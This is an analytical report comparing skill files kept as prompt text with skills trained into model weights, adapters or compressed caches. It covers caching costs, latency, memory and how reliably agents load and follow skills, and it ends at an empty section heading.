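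Moving to a different base model would take much longer. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), which examined Cursor among other companies, found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor may drop such models because of geopolitical risk. By Cursor's account, 85 percent of the computing behind Composer 2.5 went into its own additional training. Cursor would have to repeat much of that training on a new base model, although it could reuse the tasks and scoring rules. A skill file might need only light editing to work with the new model.

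Cursor is already moving in that direction. SpaceX has acquired the company, and Cursor and SpaceX's AI division are training a much larger model from scratch. They also released Grok 4.5 together in July 2026. Cursor removed Composer 2 from its documentation at the same time, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), less than four months after the model's launch.

Even Cursor leaves some skills as text. One of its internal tests measures how well a model follows system prompts, users' requests, rules and skills. The company trains what every Cursor session has in common into the weights, and customers can still supply their own instructions.

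### Dividing skills between weights and text

*SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for making such a division. Procedures that transfer across tasks and environments, such as systematic debugging, code review and table extraction, would be trained into the weights. Skills that depend on a private interface, a particular system or task-specific information would stay as text, because they are useful to fewer people and some need outside information or functions that weights cannot supply.

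The researchers' main reason for training skills into the weights is that agents seldom use them otherwise. Of about 3.35 million real agent sessions they collected, only 3.2 percent loaded a skill successfully and then took a further action. They conclude that most users miss the benefit of skills. But the figure doesn't show how many of the other sessions needed a skill, so it isn't a failure rate.

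To apply the rule, they had Claude Opus 4.8 rate each use of a skill from 1 (specific to its task) to 5 (broadly reusable). They then edited each session that had gone well and in which the agent had applied a skill rated at least 4, removing the skill text and the call that loaded it but keeping the agent's later actions. Training on these edited sessions teaches the model to act as if it had read the skill. They also mixed in unedited sessions in which agents opened task-specific skills. The larger of their two models opened such skills in 65 percent of test cases when trained with these sessions and 7 percent when trained without them.

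The rating applies to a whole skill, but most of the steps in the spreadsheet procedure have a general part and a company part:

| Step | Train into the weights | Keep as text or a script |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Notice mixed formats and ambiguous dates such as 03/04 | The format this company uses |
| Duplicate customers | Compare names, addresses and tax numbers before merging | Keep the older account number |
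| Missing invoice numbers | Flag the gap and never invent a number | How to query the company's invoicing system |
| Foreign currency | Use the rate for the invoice date and record it | Where to find the approved rates |
| Column totals | Check totals after every change | The script that checks them |
| Stopping to ask | Recognize when two records conflict | Whom to ask, and above what amount |

Sorting the steps this way also avoids a problem with the editing method. If the trainer removes a skill file from a session but keeps an account code the agent read in it, the model learns to write a number that nothing in its context supports, and may keep writing it after the company changes the code. How often a fact changes matters separately from how widely it applies, since a tax rate can be the same for every company in a country and still change next year.

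A capable model already does most of the general parts, at least when reminded. The spreadsheet company would gain little by training them into the weights itself. The model's developer has more reason to do so, because every customer who cleans spreadsheets would benefit. On this reading, the division is close to Amodei's position.

Two cases don't fit the rule well. Cursor's tools belong to one product, so using them would count as a task-specific skill, yet Cursor has good reasons to train that skill into the weights. Every session involves the tools, they are hard to describe, and Cursor controls both the tools and the model. The clerk's knack for matching supplier names is private to the company, but the clerk can't put it into words. The company could keep a list of past matches for the agent to search, or train a LoRA adapter on the clerk's corrections. Under a better rule, the choice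 would also depend on how often a skill is used, whether anyone can put it into words, and who can afford to retrain the model.

### Where the three views disagree

The choice between keeping skills as text, training them in and dividing them depends on six points of fact:

- Price: how many uses it takes for shorter prompts to repay the cost of training, when cached text already costs a fraction of the normal rate.
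- Delay: whether loading a skill and reading its stored keys and values slows an agent enough for users to notice.
- Reliable use: how often agents fail to open or follow a skill they need, and how often trained agents apply one where it doesn't belong. For the divided view, it also matters whether training in some skills makes an agent neglect the rest.
- Task performance: whether a trained model without the text can match or beat the same model with well-written text.
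- Generalization: whether a procedure learned from examples carries over to new cases as well as a written one does. The divided view relies heavily on this, because it trains in the procedures that are supposed to transfer.
- Ease of change: how much work it takes to correct or remove one rule without disturbing others, and to move a skill to a new model.

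## What a skill costs once the prompt is cached

Whether training a skill into the weights saves money depends on what providers charge for ordinary input, cache writes, cache reads and output, which includes the model's reasoning. The table shows late-2026 prices in dollars per million tokens, taken from Anthropic's and OpenAI's price lists and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Many companies host the two open-weight models in the last rows, so the table gives typical prices for them from *Prompt Caching*, a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

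| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output | Read as share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 10% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 5% |
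| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 3.00 (3.75 from January 12, 2027) | 0.15 | 15.00 | 5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 | 2% |

In October 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cache reads on all its models. It first lowered that rate on September 1, 2026, with Fable 5.1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the base price stayed at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Cache reads on Fable 5.1 cost $0.25 per million tokens, or 2.5 percent of the input price, compared with $1 at the old rate. Opus 5.5 followed with a rate of 5 percent. Its input and output cost 20 percent less than on Opus 5, and its cache reads cost 60 percent less. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* notes that cache reads are a large share of the cost of long agent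 work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model then lowered the input price to $8 and cache reads to $0.20.

OpenAI and Google have also cut their cache-read rates. OpenAI's fell from 10 percent on GPT-6 Astra to 5 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's fell from 10 percent on its Gemini 3 models to 5 percent on Gemini 4. Some models still have higher rates, with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Haiku 5.5 at 10 percent and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 25 percent.

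### The cost of one skill in one session

Suppose a skill of S tokens is in the prompt for n calls, and nothing is cached when the session starts. The first call stores the text at the write price w. Each of the other n − 1 calls reads it at the read price r. The skill therefore costs

C = S × (w + (n − 1) × r)

With caching, pasting the 3,000-token spreadsheet procedure into the prompt of a 20-call session on Opus 5.5 costs 3,000 × ($5 + 19 × $0.20) / 1,000,000, or $0.0264. Without caching, the company would pay the input price of $4 per million tokens for all 60,000 tokens, or $0.24. At Opus 5's prices, the cached procedure would cost about $0.047.

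The single cache write now accounts for $0.015 of the $0.0264, so even if Anthropic made cache reads free, that would save little more than a cent. Sharing the cache between sessions saves more. If another employee started a session with the same opening text a few minutes earlier, all 20 calls are reads and the procedure costs $0.012.

Two or three cents is also a small part of the session's cost. Suppose the session starts with 15,000 tokens of system prompt, tool definitions and user request, and each call adds 500 tokens of model output and 2,000 tokens of tool results. Over 20 calls, the agent program writes 62,500 tokens to the cache and reads 712,500, and the model writes 10,000. On Opus 5.5 this costs $0.31 for writes, $0.14 for reads and $0.20 for output, or about $0.66 in all, to which the skill adds 4 percent.

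### How many sessions would repay the training

If training costs T and removes the skill text completely, the break-even volume is T / C. Take a training project of $10,000, a figure assumed here for the sake of the arithmetic. On Opus 5.5 it would need about 379,000 sessions to pay for itself, compared with 42,000 if the text were uncached. Caching has therefore made the case for training about nine times harder on this count. The result varies a good deal between models:

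| Model | Skill text per session, cached | Skill text per session, uncached | Sessions to repay $10,000, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.0414 | $0.48 | 242,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.0264 | $0.24 | 379,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.0528 | $0.48 | 189,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0132 | $0.12 | 758,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $0.0176 | $0.18 | 570,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.0174 | $0.12 | 575,000 |
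| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.0012 | $0.018 | 8.1 million |

Published prices suggest that $10,000 is a reasonable guess for the cost of training one modest skill into a model's weights. OpenAI charges its remaining fine-tuning customers $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1. One pass through a thousand example sessions of the length above, or about 63 million tokens, would cost about $1,600. OpenAI's October price for reinforcement learning on an older model, o4-mini, was $100 an hour, so $10,000 would have bought 100 hours. Reinforcement learning on an open model might involve 10,000 practice sessions, which alone would cost about $3,700 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices. These figures leave out the people who collect good examples, write the scoring rule and test the result, and their time could easily cost more than the computing.

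Projects that cover a whole profession are far more expensive. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, trained its first model on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, according to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*. That is about 216,000 chip-hours, or more than $1 million at an assumed $5 per chip-hour, even though Harvey trained only a LoRA adapter. This figure excludes the cost of the legal experts who supplied and checked the data. Harvey was teaching the model to handle long legal assignments in general, so its spending is a poor guide to the cost of teaching a single procedure.

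The company also has limited time to reach the break-even volume. If it cleans 50 spreadsheets a day, 379,000 sessions will take about 21 years. OpenAI will retire the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 in January 2027, 21 months after its release, and it shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base model. To recover $10,000 at Opus 5.5's prices in 21 months, the company would need to run about 590 sessions a day from the day the model is released.

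A fine-tuned model may become poor value well before its provider retires it. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million tokens for input, $0.75 for cached input and $12 for output. At those prices, the illustrative session would cost $0.84 with no skill text in the prompt. The same session would cost $0.34 on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol with the full procedure in the prompt. To match that cost, the fine-tuned model would have to finish the session in less than half as many tokens.

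Most companies can no longer train OpenAI's models. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a speaker from Harvey recalled that extra training used not to be worthwhile because the next base model would quickly match the gains. The speaker thought this had changed because open models are now strong enough to reach the frontier on a particular kind of task. This argument is about quality rather than savings on prompt text.

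Fine-tuning to shorten prompts can still be worthwhile at very high volume. In 2024, before it offered prompt caching, OpenAI described how the job site Indeed had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write personalized recommendations. The trained model needed 80 percent fewer prompt tokens, and Indeed went from less than one million messages a month to roughly 20 million. If the deleted text had been identical in every message, a cache that charges 5 percent of the normal input price for reads would capture most of that saving today. For every 100 original prompt tokens, Indeed would pay for the equivalent of 24 with caching and 20 with training, which is 17 percent less.

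If an agent handled 20 million messages a month and read a 3,000-token procedure from the cache once per message, the procedure would cost $12,000 a month on Opus 5.5. A $10,000 project to remove it from the prompt would pay for itself in 25 days. On Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic offers for high-volume work, the procedure would cost $600 a month, and the project would take nearly 17 months to pay for itself. Work at this volume usually goes to a cheap model, so shortening the prompt saves less money.

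### A library of 100 skills

Anthropic charges the same per-token rate across the million-token window, which makes it possible to put a whole library of procedures in the prompt. A hundred procedures of 3,000 tokens each take up 300,000 tokens and cost $2.64 per session on Opus 5.5 from a cold cache. That is four times the cost of everything else in the illustrative session, and the agent needs perhaps one percent of the text.

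With progressive disclosure, the prompt contains 100 skill descriptions of about 100 tokens each, and these 10,000 tokens cost $0.088. Opening one skill file on the first call adds $0.026, for a total of about $0.11. If another session has already cached the opening text, the full library costs $1.20, and the descriptions plus one loaded skill cost about $0.07.

Suppose the company spent $1 million to train all 100 skills into a model, at $10,000 each. At these prices, it would recover that money after 379,000 sessions if the alternative were pasting the library into every prompt, but only after 8.8 million if the alternative were loading skills on demand. Moving the text out of the prompt and into files saves 96 percent as much per session as training would, and requires only that someone write the descriptions.

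Once a library has more than about 30 skills, their descriptions together cost more than the one skill the agent loads. A company with thousands of skills might therefore want to shorten or group its descriptions before considering training.

Long prompts are especially expensive on Haiku 5.5 because Anthropic charges five times as much for every token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The full library would cost about $0.47 a session on this model, while the descriptions and one loaded skill would cost about $0.004.

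### What can change the result

The formula assumes that the cache works on every call. Anthropic counts the five-minute lifetime from the start of a request, so if the model takes four minutes to write a reply, the next request must begin within about one minute to use the cache. If the employee goes for coffee after the tenth call and the cache expires, the agent program must write 37,500 tokens of conversation to the cache again, which costs $0.18 more than reading them. Writing the skill to the cache again costs an extra $0.014, which is the only part of the added cost that training would avoid.

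Anthropic's one-hour cache raises the write price on Opus 5.5 from $5 to $8 per million tokens. Over a whole session, the extra cost is about the same as rewriting an expired five-minute cache after one coffee break, so the one-hour cache saves money only when people regularly take several breaks. OpenAI's ordinary cache lasts 30 minutes for the same 25 percent write surcharge as Anthropic's five-minute cache, so breaks are less of a problem there.

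A badly arranged prompt can cost more with caching than without it. Anthropic's customers can place a marker by hand to show where the reusable part of a prompt ends. If they put it on a block containing the current time, every request stores a new cache entry and none reuses an old one. The spreadsheet procedure then incurs 20 cache writes and costs $0.30 a session, compared with $0.24 without caching. The company could save more by moving the marker up one block than by training, even though training would seem to pay for itself after 33,000 sessions at that price. Changing the tool definitions partway through a session also breaks the cache, although Anthropic now has a way to append new tools for some models without breaking it. Sessions that start at the same moment can't share a cache either, because an entry becomes available only when the first reply begins.

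The formula also leaves out the extra call that loads a skill on demand. At the start of the illustrative session, the model rereads 15,000 tokens in that call for $0.003 and writes a command of perhaps 100 tokens for $0.002. Internalizing the skill would also save this half cent, lowering the break-even volume to about 325,000 sessions. Later in a long session, when the conversation has reached 200,000 tokens, rereading it once costs $0.04, which is more than the skill's text will cost for the rest of a typical task.

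Output length is the most important of these factors. On Opus 5.5, one output token costs as much as 100 tokens read from the cache. Counting only the price of output, removing the spreadsheet procedure saves as much as writing 1,320 fewer tokens, or 66 per call. The total is closer to 1,000 once we include the cost of storing the model's output and sending it back on later calls. The whole saving could disappear if the trained model reasons a little longer than the original, or double if it reasons less.

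The last call in the illustrative session costs about 3.5 cents, so a written skill that prevents a single late mistake saves enough to cover the cost of its text. If the fine-tuned version is slightly less dependable and the agent has to redo one step in every session, the company loses money on every session, even after it has paid off the training.

### Saving tokens and changing models

The largest reported savings from fine-tuning come from replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one. Fireworks AI, which supplied infrastructure for Cursor's training, worked with Harvey on 100 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. Each task consists of an instruction from a law-firm partner and a set of client documents, and the work passes in full only if it meets every criterion on an expert's list. Fireworks ran the open model Kimi K2.6 on benchmark tasks, then fine-tuned it to imitate the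 attempts that met the criteria. The fine-tuned model completed the 100 test tasks for $84, compared with $954 for Claude Opus 4.7.

| System | Cost of 100 tasks | Tasks passed in full | Average share of criteria met | Cost per task passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, untrained | $75 | 11 | 86.3% | $6.82 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | $84 | 15 | 87.6% | $5.60 |
| GLM 5.1 | $121 | 12 | 89.2% | $10.08 |
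| GPT-5.5 | $560 | 11 | 89.2% | $50.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $954 | 14 | 91.1% | $68.14 |

The untrained Kimi K2.6 cost $75, which was $879 less than Opus 4.7. The fine-tuned version cost $9 more than the untrained one, so the saving over Opus 4.7 came entirely from the cheaper base model. Fine-tuning raised the number of tasks passed in full from 11 to 15 out of 100, which reduced the cost of each success by 18 percent. With so few tasks, that increase could be luck, and so could the fine-tuned model's lead over Opus 4.7, which met more of the criteria on average.

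Fireworks also tried changing how the agent works instead of training it, by letting GLM 5.1, another open model, call Opus 4.7 for advice. GLM called Opus less than once per task on average, and the pair passed 18 tasks for $368, which beat either model working alone.

Fireworks estimated these costs from list prices, and the price gap between open and closed models has narrowed since. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for input and output and the same for cache reads, so the example spreadsheet session costs $0.37 on Kimi and $0.66 on Opus. A customer would not get the elevenfold saving in Fireworks' comparison unless Kimi also used far fewer tokens.

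Harvey's own model, Tenet, shows the same pattern. Harvey trained it from a newer open model, Kimi K3, by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Because using more tokens raises the cost, the scoring favored attempts that reached the same quality with fewer. Even so, Fireworks AI puts Tenet's cost at $5.92 per task, against $5.62 for the original Kimi K3. But Tenet completed almost twice as many of the benchmark's held-out tasks, so the cost per completed task fell by nearly half.

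Training can save many more tokens when the agent would otherwise have to search for information. In another Harvey experiment, an agent had to find relevant precedents in about 100 million tokens of invented client files. Without prior information about the firm, the model reread the same files for every question. Harvey and a company called Engram had a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, process the files in advance and store what it learned partly in its weights and partly in a million tokens of structured notes. Total tokens in completed tasks fell by 58 percent. This is the strongest evidence here that training can save tokens, although it involves a large body of facts instead of a short procedure, and the text notes account for some of the savings. Harvey also reports a 90 percent lower cost per query than with leading models, but part of that reduction comes from using a much smaller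 model.

The spreadsheet company could also save money by switching to a cheaper model. Suppose Opus 5.5 cleans the company's sheets well, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fails even with the procedure in its prompt but would succeed after $10,000 of training. If both models used the same number of tokens, each session would cost about $0.035 with Flash instead of $0.68 with Opus. The training would pay for itself after about 15,500 sessions, or ten months at 50 sessions a day, whereas it would take 21 years if the company saved only on prompt text.

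This calculation holds only if a host serves the company's trained model at ordinary per-token prices. Google charges the same for a tuned model as for its base model in its global region, but 1.5 times as much elsewhere. A company that runs its own model replaces a variable cost with a fixed one. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* gives this as the commercial logic behind Tenet. The fixed cost suits Harvey's volume, but the spreadsheet company would pay $120 a day to rent one chip around the clock at an assumed $5 an hour, while its entire bill for 50 sessions on Opus 5.5 is $34.

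The company may not need to train the cheaper model. It can give DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the same SKILL.md, which costs about a tenth of a cent per session, and check the results on a few hundred old spreadsheets. If the results are correct, the company gets almost the entire saving and can still edit the procedure.

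## Speed and memory when skill text stays in the context

Prompt caching lowers the price of reusing a skill's text, but the hardware must still hold the text's keys and values in memory and, with standard attention, read all of them for every token the model generates.

An 80-layer model like Llama 3.1 70B stores about 0.33 MB for each token of context (2 × 80 layers × 8 KV heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes). The 3,000-token spreadsheet procedure takes up about 1 GB. A library of 100 such procedures, all pasted into the prompt, takes up 98 GB, compared with 140 GB for the model's weights.

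These sizes limit how fast the model can write. Suppose its chips can together read 10 terabytes of memory a second. For each token, reading the weights takes 14 milliseconds, reading the procedure adds 0.1 and reading the library adds nearly 10. The agent writes about 10,000 tokens in the 20-call spreadsheet session, so it spends 140 seconds reading weights. Loading the one procedure adds one second, or less than 1 percent, while pasting in the library adds 98 seconds, or 70 percent.

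Servers usually run many sessions at once. They read the weights once for the whole group, but each session has its own cache, so memory often limits how many sessions fit. The conversation in the spreadsheet session averages about 39,000 tokens, or nearly 13 GB of cache, and the procedure adds 8 percent. A server with room for 100 of these sessions would have room for about 93 if each one loaded the procedure. If the procedure is at the start of every prompt, the sessions can share one copy, but a skill loaded on demand needs a separate copy in each session.

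### Models that store and read less

Newer designs have made this burden much smaller. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens in context, the larger V4 model needs 10 percent of V3.2's KV cache and 27 percent of its computation per token. The open-weight model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the same company, reduces the cache further, to 890 bytes per token. At that size, the spreadsheet procedure takes up 2.7 MB and the library 267 MB, about 370 times less than in the 80-layer model. The model also keeps a small extra store for the latest 128 tokens, which doesn't grow with the context.

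Only four of the model's 40 layers compute and store entries for the whole context, and later layers reuse them. Three of those four layers store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes because the model stores most of the numbers in four bits each instead of 16.

The model also reads less. A small component called an indexer scores the stored entries, and each layer that uses them reads only the 512 that score highest, plus the latest tokens. Some layers still score every entry, so the computation for each new token grows with context length, rising by a quarter between 4,000 and a million tokens. DeepSeek-AI reports that V4.1 Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash, but it is also larger and was trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't show how compression affects quality.

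*OpenAttention* (2026) describes a method that keeps every entry but reads only a few of them, which saves reading time but no memory. When it read 3 percent of entries, its accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of full attention at every length from 16,000 to 96,000 tokens. Other methods save memory by permanently deleting entries, but they lose accuracy when they keep too few. This is a risk for skills because the agent may need a rule ten calls after the server has deleted it.

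### How much waiting does caching remove?

Lumer and colleagues measured the cost and delay of agents that used caching. They took research questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks in 22 fields, and had agents search the web repeatedly before writing an answer. They ran 40 sessions per model in each condition. They measured delay as the time to first token, which is the time from sending a request to receiving the first piece of the reply.

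In the uncached baseline, a random identifier at the top of the prompt prevented caching. With no identifier, the provider could cache the full conversation. An identifier at the end of the system prompt limited reuse to the system prompt. The last condition also had an identifier after each tool result, to keep search results out of the cache. The table shows the percentage reduction in cost, then in time to first token. A minus sign means the wait grew longer.

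| Model | Full conversation | System prompt only | Tool results excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3 / 9.5 | 81.4 / 10.5 | 79.6 / 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8 / 21.8 | 78.5 / 22.9 | 78.1 / 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3 / 6.0 | 41.4 / 6.1 | 27.8 / −2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8 / −8.8 | 45.9 / 30.9 | 46.8 / 28.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 13 to 31 percent for the reduction in waiting, which leaves out Gemini's 6 percent.

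Cost fell much further than waiting time because providers set the price of cached tokens. At the time, cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price on three of the models and half on GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's bill never fell by more than about half. Google's automatic caching did not guarantee savings, which may be why Gemini's bill fell less than its discount would suggest.

The time saved depends on how much prefill the hardware skips. Chips process many prompt tokens in parallel, so prefill is often a modest part of the wait. The rest includes network delay, queues and the processing of new text. In a further test with a 50,000-token prompt, caching cut GPT-4o's wait from 4.29 seconds to 1.70, saving about 0.05 seconds per 1,000 tokens. At this rate, the spreadsheet procedure would add about 0.16 seconds to each uncached call, or about three seconds over 20 calls. With caching, the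 0.16-second delay would occur only once in the session.

Small differences in these times deserve little weight. With a 500-token prompt, too short for caching, three models were 10 to 18 percent slower than the baseline, which the researchers attribute to variation between servers. Those follow-up tests were noisier than the main ones. The study also leaves out the time a model takes to write the rest of its reply.

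### When a few seconds matter

Loading a skill on demand adds a model call. As a rough estimate, GPT-4o's wait with a cached prompt is 1.7 seconds. Writing a 100-token command to open the file takes another second if the model writes 100 tokens a second, and processing the procedure takes 0.16 seconds. The total is close to three seconds, nearly all of it from the extra call. If the skill refers to a second file, opening that file may add another call.

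Three seconds of silence is awkward in a phone conversation, so a voice agent should have its usual procedures either cached in the prompt or trained into its weights. If the text is cached, training would reduce the delay only slightly, unless the prompt is very long or the model is slow to read it. The same applies to a coding assistant that suggests the next line while a developer types. In a coding task that takes several minutes, the developer would hardly notice an extra call to load a procedure.

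At the same assumed speeds, the spreadsheet session takes a little over two minutes, and opening the skill file adds about 2 percent. An agent program could avoid that delay by inserting the procedure automatically whenever a user attaches a spreadsheet. If the company cleans its sheets overnight, the delay doesn't matter, but whoever runs the servers still has to provide the memory.

Memory is most likely to be the deciding factor on laptops and phones. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) reports that the KV cache of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, takes about 141 MiB per 1,000 tokens. The spreadsheet procedure needs 423 MiB, which a laptop can probably spare. The full library needs 41 GiB, more memory than most laptops have. Loading one skill at a time mostly solves this, but a device with very little memory may need something smaller than ordinary cached text.

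### Training a smaller cache

One option is to train a small KV cache to replace a long text. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) calls such a cache a cartridge. The model's weights stay unchanged, and the cache holds keys and values for p tokens, where p is much smaller than the length of the text. Training starts from the keys and values of the text's first p tokens.

The model then reads the text in chunks and writes questions and answers about each one. Training uses context distillation, with the chunk as the context, but adjusts only the numbers in the small cache. When the researchers trained cartridges simply to reproduce the text, instead of on these questions and answers, the model memorized the text but did poorly on other kinds of requests.

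On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges matched the quality of in-context learning while using 38.6 times less memory on average. Peak throughput, the most tokens a server can generate per second across all its users, was 26.4 times higher, though a single user would not see a speedup of that size. Training a cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $20, assuming $5 per chip-hour.

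Cartridges also damaged the model's other abilities less than LoRA adapters trained on the same material. As the adapters got larger, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 percent. With larger cartridges, it fell only to 54.3 percent.

Shrinking a short skill saves much less memory than shrinking a long document. Shrinking the spreadsheet procedure tenfold would save 0.9 GB on the 80-layer model, about 7 percent of the average session's cache. It would save almost nothing on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

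How far a text can shrink also depends on what it contains. Hardalov and colleagues trained a separate cartridge for each document and gave Qwen3-8B the right one for every question:

| Documents | Full text | 2 times smaller | 20 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM technical support notes | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Patient records | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Company financial reports | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |

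The support notes are the closest of these to skills, and compressing them caused no clear loss. But the test required the model to find answers in the notes, not to carry out their steps. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Resolution Procedural Knowledge Compression for Large Language Models* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a model with a compressed skill could still answer a factual question about it but failed a task that required following the procedure. The paper's own method compresses skills more cautiously, to between 30 and 60 percent of their original length. If none of the shorter versions passes a test against the full text, the system uses the original.

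Combining cartridges is difficult too. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that pairs of separately trained cartridges worked together without further training. But when Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 at once, one per patient, accuracy fell to 26.0 percent, from 73.6 percent with only the relevant patient's cartridge loaded. Training the cartridges together, with others present as distractions, raised accuracy with all 20 loaded to 77.8 percent. A company that adds a skill every week would have to check whether each new cartridge interferes with the old ones.

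Cartridges also fit badly with progressive disclosure. In these experiments, the cartridge comes before the conversation, so if the agent needs another skill halfway through, adding a new cartridge invalidates the cached conversation. Ordinary skill text can go at the end without invalidating the cache.

People can't read a cartridge either, because its keys and values no longer correspond to particular words after training. Hardalov and colleagues warn that a cartridge may retain private information in a form that is hard to check or remove.

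### Turning a skill into an adapter

*LatentSkill* (2026) converts the skill into a LoRA adapter instead. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that produces weights for another network, reads the skill text once and generates the adapter. The agent program then attaches the adapter to the model and leaves the skill text out of the prompt. If someone edits the skill, the hypernetwork generates a new adapter without another training run.

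The hypernetwork is trained in two stages. It first learns from about 171,000 skill documents to produce adapters that let the main model, Qwen3-8B, reproduce or complete each document. It then learns from successful task transcripts written by OpenAI's o3, so that the adapters also help the model act. Qwen3-8B stays frozen throughout. *Parametric Skills* (2026) describes a similar system.

The tests covered a set of questions that require searching for information, as well as ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf.

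| Test | Success with skill text | Success with adapter | Reduction in tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, "seen" tasks | 52.9% | 74.3% | 63.6% (prompt only) |
| ALFWorld, "unseen" tasks | 56.0% | 69.4% | 64.2% (prompt only) |
| Search questions | 32.6% | 35.6% | 71.8% |

These are large savings in tokens, but the experiments did not measure elapsed time or compare the adapter with a cached prompt. Since caching already removes most of the delay from repeated text, the time saved could be much smaller. Shorter replies may matter more, as the agent with the adapter wrote about 37 percent fewer tokens per game on the seen tasks and about 12 percent fewer on the unseen ones.

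The accuracy gains also need caution. Qwen3-8B used the written skills poorly. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 10.3 without a skill, 6.7 with the skill text and 23.9 with the adapter. A stronger model might follow the text well and gain less from an adapter. The adapter's strength also needs tuning, and the 74.3 percent success rate came from the best of nine settings. At twice that strength, success fell to 22.9 percent, below the 43.6 percent the model achieved without a skill. The experiments also assumed that the system had already picked the right skill.

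Each adapter from LatentSkill's hypernetwork still takes up about 44 MB of memory (21.8 million numbers at 2 bytes each), however long the skill is. On Qwen3-8B, that equals the KV cache for roughly 300 tokens of text. The adapter would therefore need about a tenth of the memory of the 3,000-token spreadsheet procedure, but would save no memory for a 300-token skill. An adapter also changes how the model computes keys and values. If the agent attaches one halfway through a session, the cached conversation no longer matches the adapted model, so the server would have to process the conversation again to get an exact result.

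The user of such an adapter can't see which instructions the model is following. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tried to recover the text by training a small text-generating component on top of the adapted model. From adapters of the LatentSkill kind, it recovered 39 to 44 percent of the key instructions in skills it had not seen, but the original documents did not support 39 percent of what it wrote. From adapters trained only to imitate the behavior a skill produces, it recovered 1 to 2 percent of the instructions, even though those adapters provided about half the benefit of the skill text.

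A company can keep SKILL.md alongside the adapter and edit it as before. But if someone changes the rule for merging duplicate customers, the company can no longer tell from the file whether the model has learned the new rule. It would have to test the adapted model on a sheet with duplicates.

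## Whether agents find the right skill and follow it

Keeping the spreadsheet procedure in SKILL.md lets anyone at the company read its rules, but the rules have no effect unless the agent opens the file and follows them. The agent may open no skill, open the wrong one, or open the right one and not follow it.

Records of ordinary use, such as the sessions SkillCore collected, can't show how often each failure happens, because nobody has marked which sessions needed a skill. Researchers avoid this problem in benchmarks by setting tasks whose relevant skills they already know. They then search each run's log for the command that opened a skill file.

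Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, compute two rates from such logs. If G is the set of skills a task needs and L is the set the agent opened, then

loaded-skill recall = |G ∩ L| / |G|

which is the share of the needed skills that the agent opened. The zero-load rate is the share of runs in which it opened none. A wrong choice shows up as a skill that is in L but not in G.

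To measure whether agents follow a skill, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, compare each run with a list of the skill's requirements. Compliance, C, is the weighted share of the prescribed steps that the agent carried out, and Boundary, B, is the weighted share of the prohibitions that it respected. Their overall score is

SU = g × (0.7 × C + 0.3 × B)

where g is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 if it didn't.

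### How small failures add up

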